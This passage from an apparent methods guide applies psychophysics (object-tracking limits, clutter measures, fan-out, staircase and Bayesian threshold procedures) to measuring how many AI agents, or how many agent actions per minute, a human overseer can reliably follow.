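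Tullo, Perico and colleagues (2020), in *Multiple object-tracking isolates feedback-specific load in attention and learning*, measured the same trade-off from right and wrong answers. They showed participants eight objects, and raised the speed after each correct trial and lowered it after each error. Only half of the 64 participants saw the correct answer after every trial. The table gives the average speed that people could follow, in centimetres per second of simulated space.

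| Targets | Speed without feedback | Speed with feedback | Targets × speed, without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 299 | 257 | 299 |
| 2 | 159 | 139 | 318 |
| 3 | 129 | 98 | 387 |
| 4 | 92 | 65 | 370 |

Adding a second target nearly halved the speed here, a larger drop than in Alvarez and Franconeri's experiment. But the speed multiplied by the number of targets, shown in the last column, changes much less than the speed itself. People seem to have had a roughly constant limit on the total movement they could follow. If the same holds for people overseeing AI agents, total actions per minute will be a better measure of load than the number of agents.

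Participants who saw the correct answers as feedback did worse. Their speed was 14% lower with one target and 29% lower with four, where the relative gap was largest. Tullo and colleagues conclude that processing feedback takes attention. An experimenter measuring an overseer's limit should therefore save feedback for practice sessions, or at least give the same amount under every condition.

### Fixed slots, a shared resource or crowding

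There are three main explanations for these limits. In the fixed-slot theory, people have a set number of pointers. In the resource theory, they divide a limited supply of attention among the targets, so each target gets less as the number grows. In the third theory, the limits come from spacing, because objects that come close together are easy to confuse, and fast objects come close together more often. Alvarez and Franconeri cite an earlier experiment in which people could pick out only two or three locations when items were close together but six or seven when they were far apart.

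Holcombe and Chen (2011), in *Exhausting attentional tracking resources with a single fast-moving object*, tested the theories by keeping objects well apart. Two discs circled the centre of the screen on an inner ring and two on an outer ring. Participants followed either one disc or one on each ring, and the speed limit was the speed at which accuracy fell to 68%. Adding a second target lowered this limit by 0.46 revolutions per second, from a little under 2. The drop was about the same whether the rings were 2 or 7 degrees of visual angle apart, which crowding does not easily explain. A set of four independent pointers does not easily explain the drop either, because it should follow two discs as fast as one. At high speeds, people following two discs did about as well as if they had followed one and guessed about the other.

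The study had only six participants, including Holcombe and Chen themselves. When they excluded their own data, adding a second target still significantly worsened performance with the wide spacing but not with the narrow one.

A single shared resource doesn't explain all the tracking results either. Chen, Howe and Holcombe (2013), in *Resource demands of object tracking and differential allocation of the resource*, found that extra targets lowered the maximum speed at which people could track when they were in the same half of the visual field as the original targets, but had no significant effect when they were in the other half. Even within one half, adding a second target had little effect at low speeds. Holcombe (2023), in *Attending to Moving Objects*, takes such findings to mean that each half of the brain has its own limit for tracking positions.

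The most recent evidence suggests that the number of targets and their speed cause errors in different ways. In *Object speed and distractor number affect performance but not attentional allocation*, Adamian, Akalan and Andersen (2026) made targets and distractors flicker at different rates to measure the brain's response to each separately. In the first experiment, 17 people followed four discs out of eight. Accuracy fell from 97% at the lowest speed to 82% at the highest, but the brain's preference for targets over distractors did not weaken detectably. In the second experiment, adding distractors also lowered accuracy without detectably weakening the preference. In an earlier study by the same laboratory, the preference did weaken as the number of targets rose.

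Adamian and colleagues measured brain responses only on trials where people tracked successfully, so they can't rule out that attention slipped on the failed trials. They also added the most sensitive set of electrodes after registering their analysis plan. Their result is still a good reason to vary number and speed separately, because two loads can reduce accuracy by similar amounts for different reasons, and an interface change that helps with one may not help with the other.

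The dispute isn't settled, but the evidence rules out a limit of four objects that holds at every speed. A threshold such as "five agents" therefore means little unless the experimenter also reports how fast the agents were working.

### Measuring clutter

Clutter is harder to quantify than the number of agents. *Clutter costs in head-mounted displays* lists several measures, including the number of objects, the density of edges and feature congestion. Feature congestion is based on how hard it would be to add a new item that stood out. A red alert is obvious on a plain grey dashboard but not on one that already uses a dozen colours.

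To compute feature congestion, software maps the colour, contrast and edge orientation in an image of the screen. It measures how much each feature varies around each point, repeats this at several scales, from fine detail to large regions, and keeps the highest value for each feature. It then combines the three features into one map using a weighted sum, and the average over that map is the clutter score. Rosenholtz, Li and Nakano (2007), in *Feature Congestion and Subband Entropy measures of visual clutter*, released MATLAB software for this, so an experimenter could score screenshots taken every few seconds during a replay.

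The score predicts search times well on some displays and badly on others. The Engineer's *clutter detector* describes an early test in which the time people took to find a symbol on a map correlated well with measured clutter. *Regional effects of clutter on human target detection performance* tested feature congestion and three other measures on photographs of natural scenes, and reports a correlation of only about 0.2 between overall clutter and search performance, which would account for about 4% of the variation. *Active visual search in naturalistic environments reflects individual differences* reports a much stronger correlation, about 0.6, between clutter and search time when people searched immersive real-world scenes. Dashboards probably resemble maps more than photographs, but nobody seems to have checked this for agent traces.

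A clutter score also ignores what the items mean. Neider and Zelinsky (2011), in *Cutting through the clutter*, had people search images of growing cities and found that objective measures added nothing to predictions based on people's own clutter ratings. They suggest that people were also reacting to conceptual congestion, such as the number of different types of building. Conceptual congestion is likely to matter more for text, since two pages of log in the same font may get nearly the same score even if one lists 30 routine file reads and the other 30 unrelated commands. For agent traces, I expect ratings from a few people who know the work to be at least as useful as the software.

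Clutter may also slow people down without making them less accurate. In *Stage-Specific Effects of Spatial Organization on Visual Search Under Clutter*, search took longer as clutter increased, especially when items were in random positions, but accuracy stayed fairly stable. An experimenter who pauses the replay and gives overseers unlimited time to search the screen could therefore conclude that clutter is harmless. In a live stream, the slower search would leave overseers less time for the next action. Experiments should test clutter at a realistic pace and record response times as well as accuracy.

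### How much an overseer can remember

The usual estimate of short-term memory capacity, from a 2001 review by Nelson Cowan, is about four chunks. A chunk is a group of items that a person remembers as a unit. The estimate applies when people can't rehearse the items or combine them into larger groups, for example because the items appear briefly or a second task prevents silent repetition. Without these restrictions, people can often recall much more. As with object tracking, researchers disagree about whether the limit comes from a fixed number of slots or a shared resource.

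How much agent activity an overseer can remember as one chunk depends on how well they understand the work. An experienced programmer may remember "edited the login function, ran the tests, edited it again" as one attempt to fix a bug, while a novice may have to remember three separate actions. If three agents together take eight actions a minute, four actions cover the last 30 seconds, while four attempts at a fix might cover several minutes.

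To measure memory load, the experimenter can keep the pace constant and ask overseers about actions that happened 10, 30, 60 and 120 seconds ago. At a constant pace, more time also means more later actions, so repeating a few of the tests at a different pace would show whether overseers forget because time passes or because newer actions interfere with their memory of older ones. The history must be hidden so that overseers can't look up the answers in a log.

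### What operators of missiles and robots can handle

*Goal-directed unequal attention allocation during multiple object tracking* describes air traffic control and camera monitoring as jobs that require people to divide attention among several moving objects. But the laboratory limit of about four objects doesn't mean an operator can monitor only four aircraft or four camera views. Aircraft have labels and camera views stay in the same place, so an operator who loses track of one can look at it again.

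A missile simulation comes closer to overseeing agents, because the missiles flew themselves and the operators intervened only to change plans. In 2007, Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain reported an experiment in which 42 US Navy personnel monitored 8, 12 or 16 missiles in flight and redirected them to urgent new targets. Performance and situation awareness were significantly worse with 16 missiles. Performance also seemed to deteriorate once operators were busy more than about 70% of the time. That percentage may be more useful for AI agents than the missile count, because the number of missiles an operator can handle depends on how often each one needs a new plan.

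One person can supervise many more machines by commanding them in groups. Julie Adams and colleagues have described field exercises in which one commander supervised a swarm of more than a hundred ground and aerial robots by choosing prepared tactics for groups instead of steering each robot. The commander's workload, as estimated from body sensors, exceeded the overload level for only a few minutes at a time. The exercises show that one person can direct a hundred robots, but not that the person knows what each robot is doing.

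The same distinction applies to the robot competition described in *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (Tranzatto, Dharmadhikari and colleagues, 2022). Each team had an hour to find 40 objects in an underground course using walking, driving or flying robots, and only one person could interact with the robots during the run. Teams earned a point for each object they identified and located to within 5 metres, and could submit only a limited number of reports, which discouraged guessing. The score measures how well the whole system performed, so a team with more independent robots could win even if its supervisor followed less of what they did.

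### Fan-out

Robotics researchers estimate how many robots one person can manage with a quantity called fan-out. It depends on two times. Neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator needs to get it going again. While one robot works alone, the operator has time to attend to neglect time divided by interaction time others. Adding the first robot gives

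$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{\text{neglect time}}{\text{interaction time}} + 1$$

Suppose an AI agent can work alone for 90 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of attention. The fan-out is 90/30 + 1, or 4. The overseer attends to agent A for the first 30 seconds, then to B, C and D in turn. They finish with D after two minutes, just as A needs attention again.

This schedule works only if every agent needs help at the right moment. If working times and interaction times instead vary randomly around the same averages, following exponential distributions, sometimes two or three agents will need attention at once and sometimes none will. Standard queueing formulas give the following results for this case.

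| Agents | Overseer busy | Average wait before the overseer starts |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 65% | 18 s |
| 4 | 79% | 31 s |

With four agents, each one spends about as long waiting for the overseer as being helped. If the 70% figure from the missile experiment applies here, the overseer should have three agents instead of four.

The simple formula also leaves out the time an overseer needs to notice that an agent has stopped and to remember what it was doing. Cummings and colleagues later extended the formula to include such waiting times. In the example, an extra 15 seconds per interaction would reduce the fan-out to 90/45 + 1, or 3, even with perfect scheduling.

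The average request time can also be misleading. In the coding logs that Zhu and colleagues collected, the average request took 4.3 minutes, but the median took only 38 seconds. If each interaction takes one minute, the fan-out is 5.3 based on the average and 1.6 based on the median. A developer with five sessions might have little to do during a few long requests and then fall behind when several short ones finish together.

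Fan-out's most important limitation for live monitoring is that it assumes the overseer can safely ignore an agent during its neglect time. It estimates how many agents a person can keep supplied with answers and instructions. An overseer who must notice a forbidden database change within a few seconds can't look away for 90 seconds.

### What should carry over to agent traces

The trade-off between number and speed should apply to agent traces in some form, because an overseer's time and attention are limited whatever they are watching, but the exact numbers probably won't carry over. In multiple object tracking, people follow targets with peripheral vision and need to know only where the targets are. An overseer has to look directly at text to read it, and agents on a dashboard usually stay in place. The separate limits for the two halves of the visual field therefore probably matter little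 for reading traces. The spacing between agents probably matters little too, as long as the cards are easy to tell apart.

Research on tracking objects with different identities is more relevant. *Design guidelines for animated data visualization based on perceptual capacity limits* (Jiang, Matuk and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence and puts the limit at three or four objects when viewers only need to follow a set, but one or two when they must also remember which object is which. The two tasks conflict. In studies the review cites, people who concentrated on positions got worse at tracking identities, even when the identities stayed visible until the test. Viewers also moved their eyes between objects more when they had to remember identities, which suggests that they were refreshing their memory of each object in turn.

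An overseer's job is easier in one way, because labels can show which agent is which. But the overseer still has to keep track of which action, goal and restrictions belong to which agent as these change. I expect overseers to mix up agents more often as the number of agents grows, even if the total pace stays the same. Grouping agents might help, since Jiang and colleagues report that people can sometimes follow three or four groups of objects instead of three or four single objects. For example, agents working on the same feature could share a panel.

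Reading agent traces probably resembles the item-by-item scan that Pylyshyn and Storm ruled out for moving crosses. A simple model shows what this would imply. Suppose an overseer looks at $n$ agents in turn for $d$ seconds each, and each agent acts at random moments at an average rate of $r$ actions a second. At any given time, the share of agents that have done something since the overseer last looked is

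$$1 - \frac{1 - e^{-x}}{x}, \qquad x = n\,d\,r$$

If the overseer spends 3 seconds on each agent and each agent acts 2.6 times a minute, the overseer is out of date on 17% of agents when watching three and 38% when watching eight. In this model, the percentage depends only on the total rate, $n \times r$, so doubling the number of agents while halving their pace doesn't change it. The model leaves out mix-ups, and real overseers would do better than a fixed rotation if the screen drew their attention to changes.

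After measuring each load separately, the experimenter can test two, four and eight agents at the same total number of actions per minute. If accuracy is equal, that total is a good summary of the load. If accuracy falls as the number of agents rises, switching between agents or mixing them up adds difficulty of its own, and the experimenter needs to report a separate limit on actions per minute for each number of agents.

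### The first load and its starting range

The team should first vary a load that it can control, that changes in small steps, and that can increase without changing the rest of the screen. For live monitoring, this is usually total actions per minute, with the number of agents fixed at what the overseers normally watch. The number of agents is a better first choice if the decision is about staffing, but it can only change by whole agents, so it gives a less precise threshold.

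The experimenter can choose a starting range for the pace by dividing 60 by the number of seconds it takes to read one action. A 12-word summary takes about 3 seconds at average reading speed, which gives 20 actions a minute. A pilot could then test paces from a quarter of this to four times as much, such as 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 actions a minute. If the test question has three equally likely answers, and overseers who are out of date have to guess, the 79% threshold under the scanning model is about 16 actions a minute. This estimate is rough, but it is well inside the range. If pilot participants aren't almost always right at the lowest pace, the question is too hard or the summaries are unclear, and the experimenter should fix that first. If they are still well above the guess rate at the highest pace, the range needs to go higher.

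If the pilot varies the number of agents first, it can start with one and go up to about twice the fan-out, with each agent working at its normal pace. With a fan-out of four, it would test one, two, four, six and eight agents.

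## Finding the threshold by raising and lowering the load

A pilot gives the experimenter a range of loads, from easy to hopeless. The experimenter then looks for the load at which accuracy falls to a chosen level, such as 79%. The simplest way is to test several fixed loads many times each. In hearing research, as Levitt (1971) describes in *Transformed Up-Down Methods in Psychoacoustics*, experimenters choose the stimulus levels beforehand, present them in random order and fit a psychometric function to the answers.

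### Testing fixed loads

Testing fixed loads takes many trials. If an overseer's true accuracy at some load is 79%, a score based on 20 questions has a standard error of 9 percentage points, and one based on 100 questions still has a standard error of 4. *Psychophysical measurements in children* (Witton, Talcott and Henning, 2017) suggests that an accurate curve may need more than 100 trials at each of at least five levels. If each trial consists of 30 seconds of replayed agent activity and 15 seconds for the question, 500 trials would take each overseer more than six hours.

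One shorter version, simulated in *Performance metrics for an application-driven selection and optimization of psychophysical sampling procedures*, used 12 levels five times each, which would take 45 minutes with agent traces. But with five questions per level, measured accuracy at each level can only be a multiple of 20%, so the estimated threshold depends heavily on the curve the analyst fits.

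Many of the trials also add little information about the threshold. If an overseer gets everything right at 5 actions a minute and guesses at 80, more questions at those two paces hardly help to locate the threshold between them. The experimenter can't leave out those paces, because the range has to include every overseer's threshold. Pooling all the answers also hides any change during the session, such as improvement with practice.

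Fixed loads are still the better choice for a team that wants the whole curve, including its steepness and the lapse rate, or that has only a few options, such as assigning two, three or four agents. They also work well for describing a group. If thirty overseers each answer 10 questions per load, the 300 answers at each load are plenty for an average curve, but each person's 10 are too few for an individual one. Fixed loads are also safer if accuracy might not fall steadily as the load rises. Levitt treats a steady rise or fall as the only essential assumption of the adaptive methods below, and accuracy probably doesn't rise or fall steadily with the amount of detail shown for each action.

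### The staircase procedure

Adaptive methods choose each load based on the answers so far. Bayesian methods update an estimate of the curve after each answer, while a staircase needs only a simple rule. A staircase for agent traces could work as follows.

1. Start at a load that is clearly easy.
2. Replay a recording at that load, pause it, and ask the test question. Use a new recording each time, so that the overseer can't answer from memory.
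3. Raise the load after a set number of correct answers in a row, such as three, and lower it after any error. Start counting correct answers again after every change.
4. Use large steps at first, and smaller ones once the staircase has changed direction twice. Each change of direction is a reversal.
5. Stop after a number of reversals fixed in advance, and use the same number for everyone. Levitt recommends at least six or eight.
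6. Discard the early reversals and average the loads at the rest. Use an even number, so that the average contains as many high turning points as low ones.

It also helps to limit the number of trials, in case the reversals come slowly. In *Effect of an auditory static distractor on the perception of an auditory moving target*, Kemp, Tarlao and colleagues (2026) stopped each staircase after 12 reversals or 60 trials, whichever came first.

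### Where each rule settles

The rule in step 3 determines which level of accuracy the staircase finds. Let $p$ be the probability of a correct answer at the current load, and suppose the load rises after $n$ correct answers in a row. The next change is a rise only if the next $n$ answers are all correct, which has probability $p^n$. Otherwise the overseer makes an error first and the load falls. At light loads a rise is more likely, and at heavy loads a fall is. The staircase therefore hovers around the load where the two are equally likely:

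$$p^n = 0.5, \qquad p = 0.5^{1/n}$$

This gives an accuracy of 50% for a rule that requires one correct answer, 70.7% for two in a row and 79.4% for three. The one-correct rule does not work for a question with two equally likely answers, because an overseer who guesses will be right half the time, and the load could keep rising long after they had lost track.

No rule of this kind settles at 75%. Kaernbach (1991), in *Simple adaptive testing with the weighted up-down method*, solved this by changing the load after every answer but making the steps unequal. Let $s_h$ be the step to a harder load after a correct answer and $s_e$ the step to an easier load after an error. On average, the load stays put when

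$$p\,s_h = (1-p)\,s_e, \qquad \frac{s_e}{s_h} = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

To find the load at which the overseer answers correctly 75% of the time, the decrease after each error must be 3 times the increase after each correct answer (0.75/0.25 = 3). The experimenter could add 1 action a minute after each correct answer and take away 3 after each error. A ratio of 4 would target 80%.

Kaernbach's weighted rule also uses more of the information in the answers. Two correct answers before an error partly offset it, whereas under the three-correct rule they have no effect. In his simulations, the weighted rule needed about 10% less testing time than the two-correct rule for the same precision. That gain is small, and the free choice of target is probably the better reason to use the weighted rule.

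Thresholds from different rules are not comparable. The table shows where each rule would settle for the three-way question and the hypothetical overseer from the first section, whose curve has a midpoint of 30 actions a minute and a spread of 5.

| Rule | Accuracy where it settles | Actions per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Harder after one correct answer | 50% | 35.3 |
| Harder after two | 70.7% | 28.4 |
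| Weighted, 3 to 1 | 75% | 27.0 |
| Harder after three | 79.4% | 25.5 |

The one-correct threshold is 38% higher than the three-correct threshold for the same person on the same display. No fixed factor can convert one to the other, because the gap depends on how steep the curve is. Suppose a second overseer has the same midpoint but a spread of 10. This overseer's thresholds would be about 41 under the one-correct rule and 21 under the three-correct rule, so they would look better than the first overseer under the one-correct rule but worse under the three-correct rule.

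The same problem affects the research on tracking moving objects. Alvarez and Franconeri's top speeds correspond to about 94% accuracy and Holcombe and Chen's to 68%, so some of the difference between the speeds comes from the different definitions of the threshold.

### Which way is up

Researchers usually name staircases by their "up" and "down" steps, which is confusing because the harder direction depends on what is being varied. In a hearing test, quieter sounds are harder to hear, so the rule that raises the difficulty after two correct answers is called "two-down, one-up". When the load is a number of agents or a pace, up is harder, so the same rule is called "two-up, one-down". Kemp and colleagues, who made sounds move faster after correct answers, use the second name and explain it. Witton and colleagues use both names for the same staircase in one article.

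The labels have also led to errors. Kaernbach's 1991 article swaps the two step sizes in its main equation. He pointed this out on a mailing list for hearing researchers (Kaernbach, 2009, *Re: Usual settings for the transformed up-down procedure*), but *Performance metrics* repeated the mistake in its own equation. Anyone who used the equation as printed would aim for 25% correct instead of 75%.

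Sometimes the numbers in a staircase's name refer to the size of the steps. In one task in Clark, Birch-Hurst and colleagues (2022), *Test-retest reliability for common tasks in vision science*, people judged which way a cloud of dots was drifting. According to the article, its "two-up, one-down" staircase lowered the share of dots moving together by 1% after a correct answer and raised it by 2% after an error. By the balance equation, those steps settle at 67% correct, though the article gives 82%. It is safer to describe a rule in terms of "harder" and "easier", and to work out its balance point from the steps.

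### A worked run

In this constructed example, an overseer watches a dashboard of scripted agents, and the load is the number of agents to follow. After each replay, the experimenter asks whether a randomly chosen agent is editing, testing or waiting. The run starts at four agents and uses the three-correct rule. The load changes by two agents until the second reversal and by one after that.

| Trials | Agents | Answers | Next load | Reversal |
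|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 4 | right, right, right | 6 | |
| 4–6 | 6 | right, right, right | 8 | |
| 7–8 | 8 | right, wrong | 6 | 1st, at 8 |
| 9–11 | 6 | right, right, right | 7 | 2nd, at 6 |
| 12–14 | 7 | right, right, right | 8 | |
| 15 | 8 | wrong | 7 | 3rd, at 8 |
| 16–17 | 7 | right, wrong | 6 | |
| 18–20 | 6 | right, right, right | 7 | 4th, at 6 |
| 21–23 | 7 | right, right, wrong | 6 | 5th, at 7 |
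| 24–25 | 6 | right, wrong | 5 | |
| 26–28 | 5 | right, right, right | 6 | 6th, at 5 |
| 29–31 | 6 | right, right, right | 7 | |
| 32–34 | 7 | right, right, right | 8 | |
| 35–36 | 8 | right, wrong | 7 | 7th, at 8 |
| 37 | 7 | wrong | 6 | |
| 38–40 | 6 | right, right, right | stop | 8th, at 6 |

The first two reversals came while the steps were still large, so the experimenter discards them. The threshold is the average of the other six:

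$$\frac{8 + 6 + 7 + 5 + 8 + 6}{6} = 6.7 \text{ agents}$$

At 45 seconds a trial, the run takes half an hour. A threshold of 6.7 agents means the overseer's accuracy probably falls below 79% between six and seven agents. The raw results are consistent with this, since over the whole run the overseer was right on 16 of 17 trials with six agents, 9 of 12 with seven, and 2 of 5 with eight.

The threshold estimate depends somewhat on the averaging method. Kaernbach prefers to average the load on every trial after the early reversals, instead of just the load at the later reversals. Doing this from trial 12 onwards gives an estimate of 6.5 agents. The experimenter should choose one method before seeing the data.

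### How staircases go wrong

A staircase produces a threshold estimate even when something has gone wrong, so the experimenter needs to plot the load on every trial and inspect the plot.

**Too few reversals.** Witton and colleagues simulated a participant with a true threshold of 10 units, in a task where a lower threshold is better. Each staircase used the two-correct rule and started at an easy level of 30. The average estimate was 16.8 when the staircases stopped after 10 reversals, 14.1 after 20 and 10.6 after 100. The estimates from short runs were too high because the runs ended before they had moved far enough from the easy starting level. The three-correct rule averaged 10.3 after 20 reversals, but it needed 146 trials instead of 67. For an overseer who starts at a light load, the same bias would make the estimated threshold too low, and the reversals in the plot would keep drifting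 upwards until the end.

**Steps of the wrong size.** If the worked run had used steps of four agents, the load would mostly have alternated between four and eight. The average would have been about six whether the overseer's true threshold was five or seven. When steps are too large, accuracy is nearly perfect at the lower load and close to chance at the higher one. Steps that are too small produce a long climb with few reversals.

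Making the first step too small reduces efficiency more than making it too large. According to Levitt, a first step half the ideal size reduces efficiency by nearly 100%, while one twice the ideal size reduces it by 25%. As a rough guide for later steps, the best size in Kaernbach's simulations was about a sixth of the distance over which true performance, with guessing removed, fell from 80% to 20%. For the hypothetical overseer above, that distance is about 14 actions a minute. The weighted rule would then raise the load by about 1.3 actions a minute after a correct answer and lower it by about 4 after an error.

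**Whole-number loads.** Suppose the load is the number of agents, and an overseer is right 95% of the time with five and 60% of the time with six. The staircase will spend most of its time moving between five and six, and the estimate will be about 5.5 wherever the curve crosses 79% between them. Reversals that alternate between two neighbouring numbers show that the steps are coarse, not that the estimate is precise. Varying the agents' pace instead of their number avoids this problem.

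If the number of agents has to vary, the 3-to-1 weighted rule is awkward because it removes three agents after each error. Kaernbach describes an alternative in which every error makes the task one step easier, but a correct answer makes it one step harder only with probability 1/3. Upward and downward steps balance when $p/3 = 1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability of a correct answer, which again gives 75%. The researchers who introduced this rule originally thought it settled at 79%.

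**Early lapses.** An overseer who presses the wrong key at an easy load can make the load fall when it should rise. Suppose the overseer in the worked run slips on the first trial. The load falls to two agents, and three correct answers bring it back to four, which counts as the first reversal. A second slip at four counts as the second reversal, so the steps shrink to one agent while the load is still far too low. The load falls to three, and the overseer then needs 12 correct answers in a row to reach seven. The turning point at three also goes into the final average and lowers it by about half an agent.

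The plot would show low early reversals followed by a long climb. *The Effects of Visual Behavior and Ego-Movement on Foveated Rendering Performance*, a virtual reality study that used a faster kind of staircase, warns that wrong answers in the first trials may stop the staircase from converging. Practice trials help, as does a preset rule for restarting a run after errors at very easy loads.

Lapses later in the run also matter. In Witton and colleagues' simulations, the average estimate after 20 reversals worsened from 14.1 to 16.5 when the participant guessed on 10% of trials. With 15 people in each group, that difference in attention would be enough to make equally able groups appear to differ in ability. A staircase can't separate lapses from real failures to follow, but the experimenter can estimate how often lapses happen by adding occasional trials at a very easy load that don't affect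 the staircase. Connolly, Zordan and McDonnell (*Perceptually-Guided Adjusted Teleporting*, 2026) used a similar check when they measured how far they could shift people's landing spots in virtual reality before they noticed. They included 10 trials with no shift in each block, and excluded the one participant out of 32 who got fewer than 70% of these right.

Overseers can work out that an error makes the next trial easier, and may then relax after one or even make one on purpose. The usual remedy is to run two staircases at once and choose between them at random on each trial, so that the last answer no longer predicts the next load. One could start at two agents and the other at ten. If both end up near the same load, that is also good evidence that neither is stuck near its starting point. Running two staircases takes roughly twice as many trials.

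Levitt describes a way to check whether one answer affects the next. The experimenter runs two identical staircases, taking the next trial from one after a correct answer and from the other after an error. If the two thresholds differ by more than chance would explain, the answers are not independent. When Levitt tried this with one listener detecting a faint tone, the thresholds differed by about 1 decibel.

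Some loads can't go below a minimum. Kemp and colleagues measured how fast a sound could circle a listener before the listener could no longer tell clockwise from anticlockwise. The sound started at 1.3 rotations a second and changed at first by 15% of that speed, so seven errors in a row from the start would have taken it below zero. One of the 18 participants in the first experiment made so many errors at low speeds that the procedure called for a negative speed in three staircases. They excluded those three and kept the participant's others. The exclusion was probably unavoidable, but it removed the runs in which the participant did worst, so the average of the remaining staircases may be too high.

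With agents, the equivalent is a long string of trials at one agent. Averaging those trials would also overstate what the overseer can follow, so it is better to report that the threshold is below the lowest load tested. For pace, the experimenter can avoid negative values by multiplying and dividing instead of adding and subtracting. *Two choices good, four choices better*, a study of depth perception, did this with the weighted rule. Each correct answer divided the depth cue by about 1.4, and each error multiplied it by about 2.8, which is three steps of 1.4. But someone who keeps failing at the lightest load may have misunderstood the question, and changing the steps won't fix that.

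### How repeatable one person's threshold is

Even when a staircase runs correctly, it can give the same person a different threshold a week later. The best evidence comes from Clark and colleagues, who gave 160 psychology undergraduates at a UK university the same four visual tasks in two sessions, one to three weeks apart. One task was multiple object tracking with a staircase that adjusted the number of targets, a close laboratory counterpart to adjusting the number of agents.

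The students tracked the targets among an equal number of distractors for 6.5 seconds and then tried to click on every target. The staircase started at three targets and used the one-correct rule, adding a target if the student found them all and removing one otherwise. It ran for 20 trials after five practice trials, and the threshold was the average number of targets over the last four steps.

The 142 students who completed the task twice had an average threshold of 4.48 targets in the first session and 4.47 in the second, but individual scores were much less stable. Clark and colleagues measured this stability with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between people. It was 0.36 (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.49), and the rest of the variation was mostly measurement error. The highest number of targets each student reached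 was only slightly more reliable, with an intraclass correlation of 0.41.

These figures make it possible to work out how much one person's score means. The scores had a standard deviation of about 0.74 targets across the two sessions, so the typical error in a single score is

$$0.74 \times \sqrt{1 - 0.36} \approx 0.6 \text{ targets}$$

A 95% margin is about twice that, or 1.2 targets either way, so a student who scored 4.5 could have a true threshold anywhere from 3.3 to 5.7. That range is wider than the spread among the students themselves, since the same figures imply that about 95% of them had true thresholds between 3.6 and 5.3. For a student who scored 5.5, the best estimate of the true threshold is only about 4.8, because high scores are partly luck.

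Comparing two people is harder still, since both scores contain error. Their thresholds would have to differ by about 1.6 targets for chance to be an unlikely explanation. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the higher scorer of two randomly chosen students would be the better tracker about 70% of the time. A single test like this would not justify giving one overseer six agents and another five.

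The test was short and coarse, which probably explains part of the problem. The number of targets changed by one on every trial, so an average over four trials could only be a whole number or a half. Clark and colleagues suggest varying the speed of the objects instead, to get a finer threshold. Their most reliable measure, a visual memory task with 184 trials, had a reliability of 0.77. Repeating the tracking test would also help. If errors in different sessions are independent, about seven sessions would raise the reliability of a student's average score to 0.8.

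The students were also quite similar to one another, which lowers reliability because it depends on how much people differ as well as on the size of the error. The same test would be more reliable in a mixed group of novices and experts. Low reliability matters much less when comparing two conditions in the same people. The group averages barely moved between sessions, and with 142 people the standard error of each was about 0.06 targets.

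Nobody seems to have measured how reliable a staircase is with agent traces. A team that wants to assign loads to individuals would have to test its own overseers at least twice, with different recordings of similar difficulty, and work out the typical error in the same way.

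## Choosing each trial from a running estimate

Trials that involve watching agents are slow. The worked staircase allowed 45 seconds for each one, but an overseer who has to work out what several agents are doing may need to watch for a minute or more before a question is fair. At 90 seconds each, 40 trials take an hour, so the experimenter doesn't have time for many that reveal little.

A staircase chooses the next load from the last few answers. A Bayesian method uses every answer so far, in these steps:

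1. List the thresholds the overseer might have and give each a probability. These starting probabilities are the prior.
2. Run a trial at some load.
3. For each candidate threshold, work out how likely the overseer's answer would have been if that threshold were the true one. Multiply the candidate's probability by this figure, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1. The new probabilities are the posterior.
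4. Choose the next load from the posterior, for example the load closest to its mean.
5. Repeat, using the posterior as the new prior, until a preset number of trials or until the remaining uncertainty is small enough.

In step 3, the experimenter has to assume a psychometric function, because the calculation uses the chance of a correct answer at every load. A staircase requires only the assumption that accuracy falls steadily as the load rises.

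### One update by hand

In this constructed example, the load is the number of agents and the threshold is the number at which accuracy falls to 50%. The overseer has almost no chance of guessing the right answer. The overseer's threshold could be 4, 8 or 12 agents, and the experimenter starts by treating these as equally likely. With eight agents on the screen, overseers with these thresholds would answer correctly with probability 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, respectively. The first trial shows eight agents, and the overseer answers incorrectly.

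| Candidate threshold | Probability before | Chance of an error | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 agents | 0.33 | 0.8 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| 8 agents | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 12 agents | 0.33 | 0.2 | 0.07 | 0.13 |

The products add up to 0.5, so dividing each by 0.5 gives the last column. The mean of the posterior is

$$\frac{8}{15} \times 4 + \frac{5}{15} \times 8 + \frac{2}{15} \times 12 = 6.4 \text{ agents}$$

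A method that tests near the mean would show six agents next. If the three curves are logistic, the chances of a correct answer with six agents are 1/3, 2/3 and 8/9. A correct answer would change the three candidates' probabilities to 0.34, 0.43 and 0.23 and raise the mean to 7.5 agents. A real run would use dozens of candidates instead of three, and later answers would usually move the estimate less.

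The calculation may give 6.4 agents, but a trial can only show a whole number of them. *Rapid Estimation of Gustatory Sensitivity Thresholds with SIAM and QUEST* had the same problem with taste solutions, and used the available concentration closest to the calculated one.

### QUEST, Psi and QUEST+

The main Bayesian methods differ in what they estimate and how they choose the next trial. QUEST, which Watson and Pelli published in 1983, estimates only the threshold, so the experimenter has to supply the rest of the curve. For example, *Estimation of Olfactory Sensitivity Using a Bayesian Adaptive Method* used QUEST for a smell test with a guess rate of one in three, the same as for the three-way question about agents. The experimenters fixed the slope at 3.5 and the lapse rate at 1%, and aimed for 80% correct.

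The Psi method, which Kontsevich and Tyler published in 1999, estimates the slope as well as the threshold. It chooses the load that should leave the least uncertainty after the next answer. The measure of uncertainty is entropy, which is zero when one candidate is certain and highest when all are equally likely. If $p_i$ is the probability of candidate $i$, the entropy in bits is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

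The experimenter doesn't know the next answer in advance, so for each possible load the software works out the entropy that would follow a correct answer and the entropy that would follow an error. It then averages the two, weighted by how likely each answer is:

$$E[H] = P(\text{correct})\,H_{\text{correct}} + P(\text{error})\,H_{\text{error}}$$

In the example with three candidates, the entropy before the first trial is 1.58 bits. A trial with eight agents is the best of the three options because it would reduce the entropy to 1.40 bits on average, compared with 1.45 for four agents and 1.51 for one. The experimenter would learn little from a trial with one agent because nearly everyone would answer correctly. After the error, the entropy rule would again give eight agents, instead of six, the number closest to the mean. The expected gains are 0.143 bits for eight and 0.136 for six, so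 either choice is reasonable.

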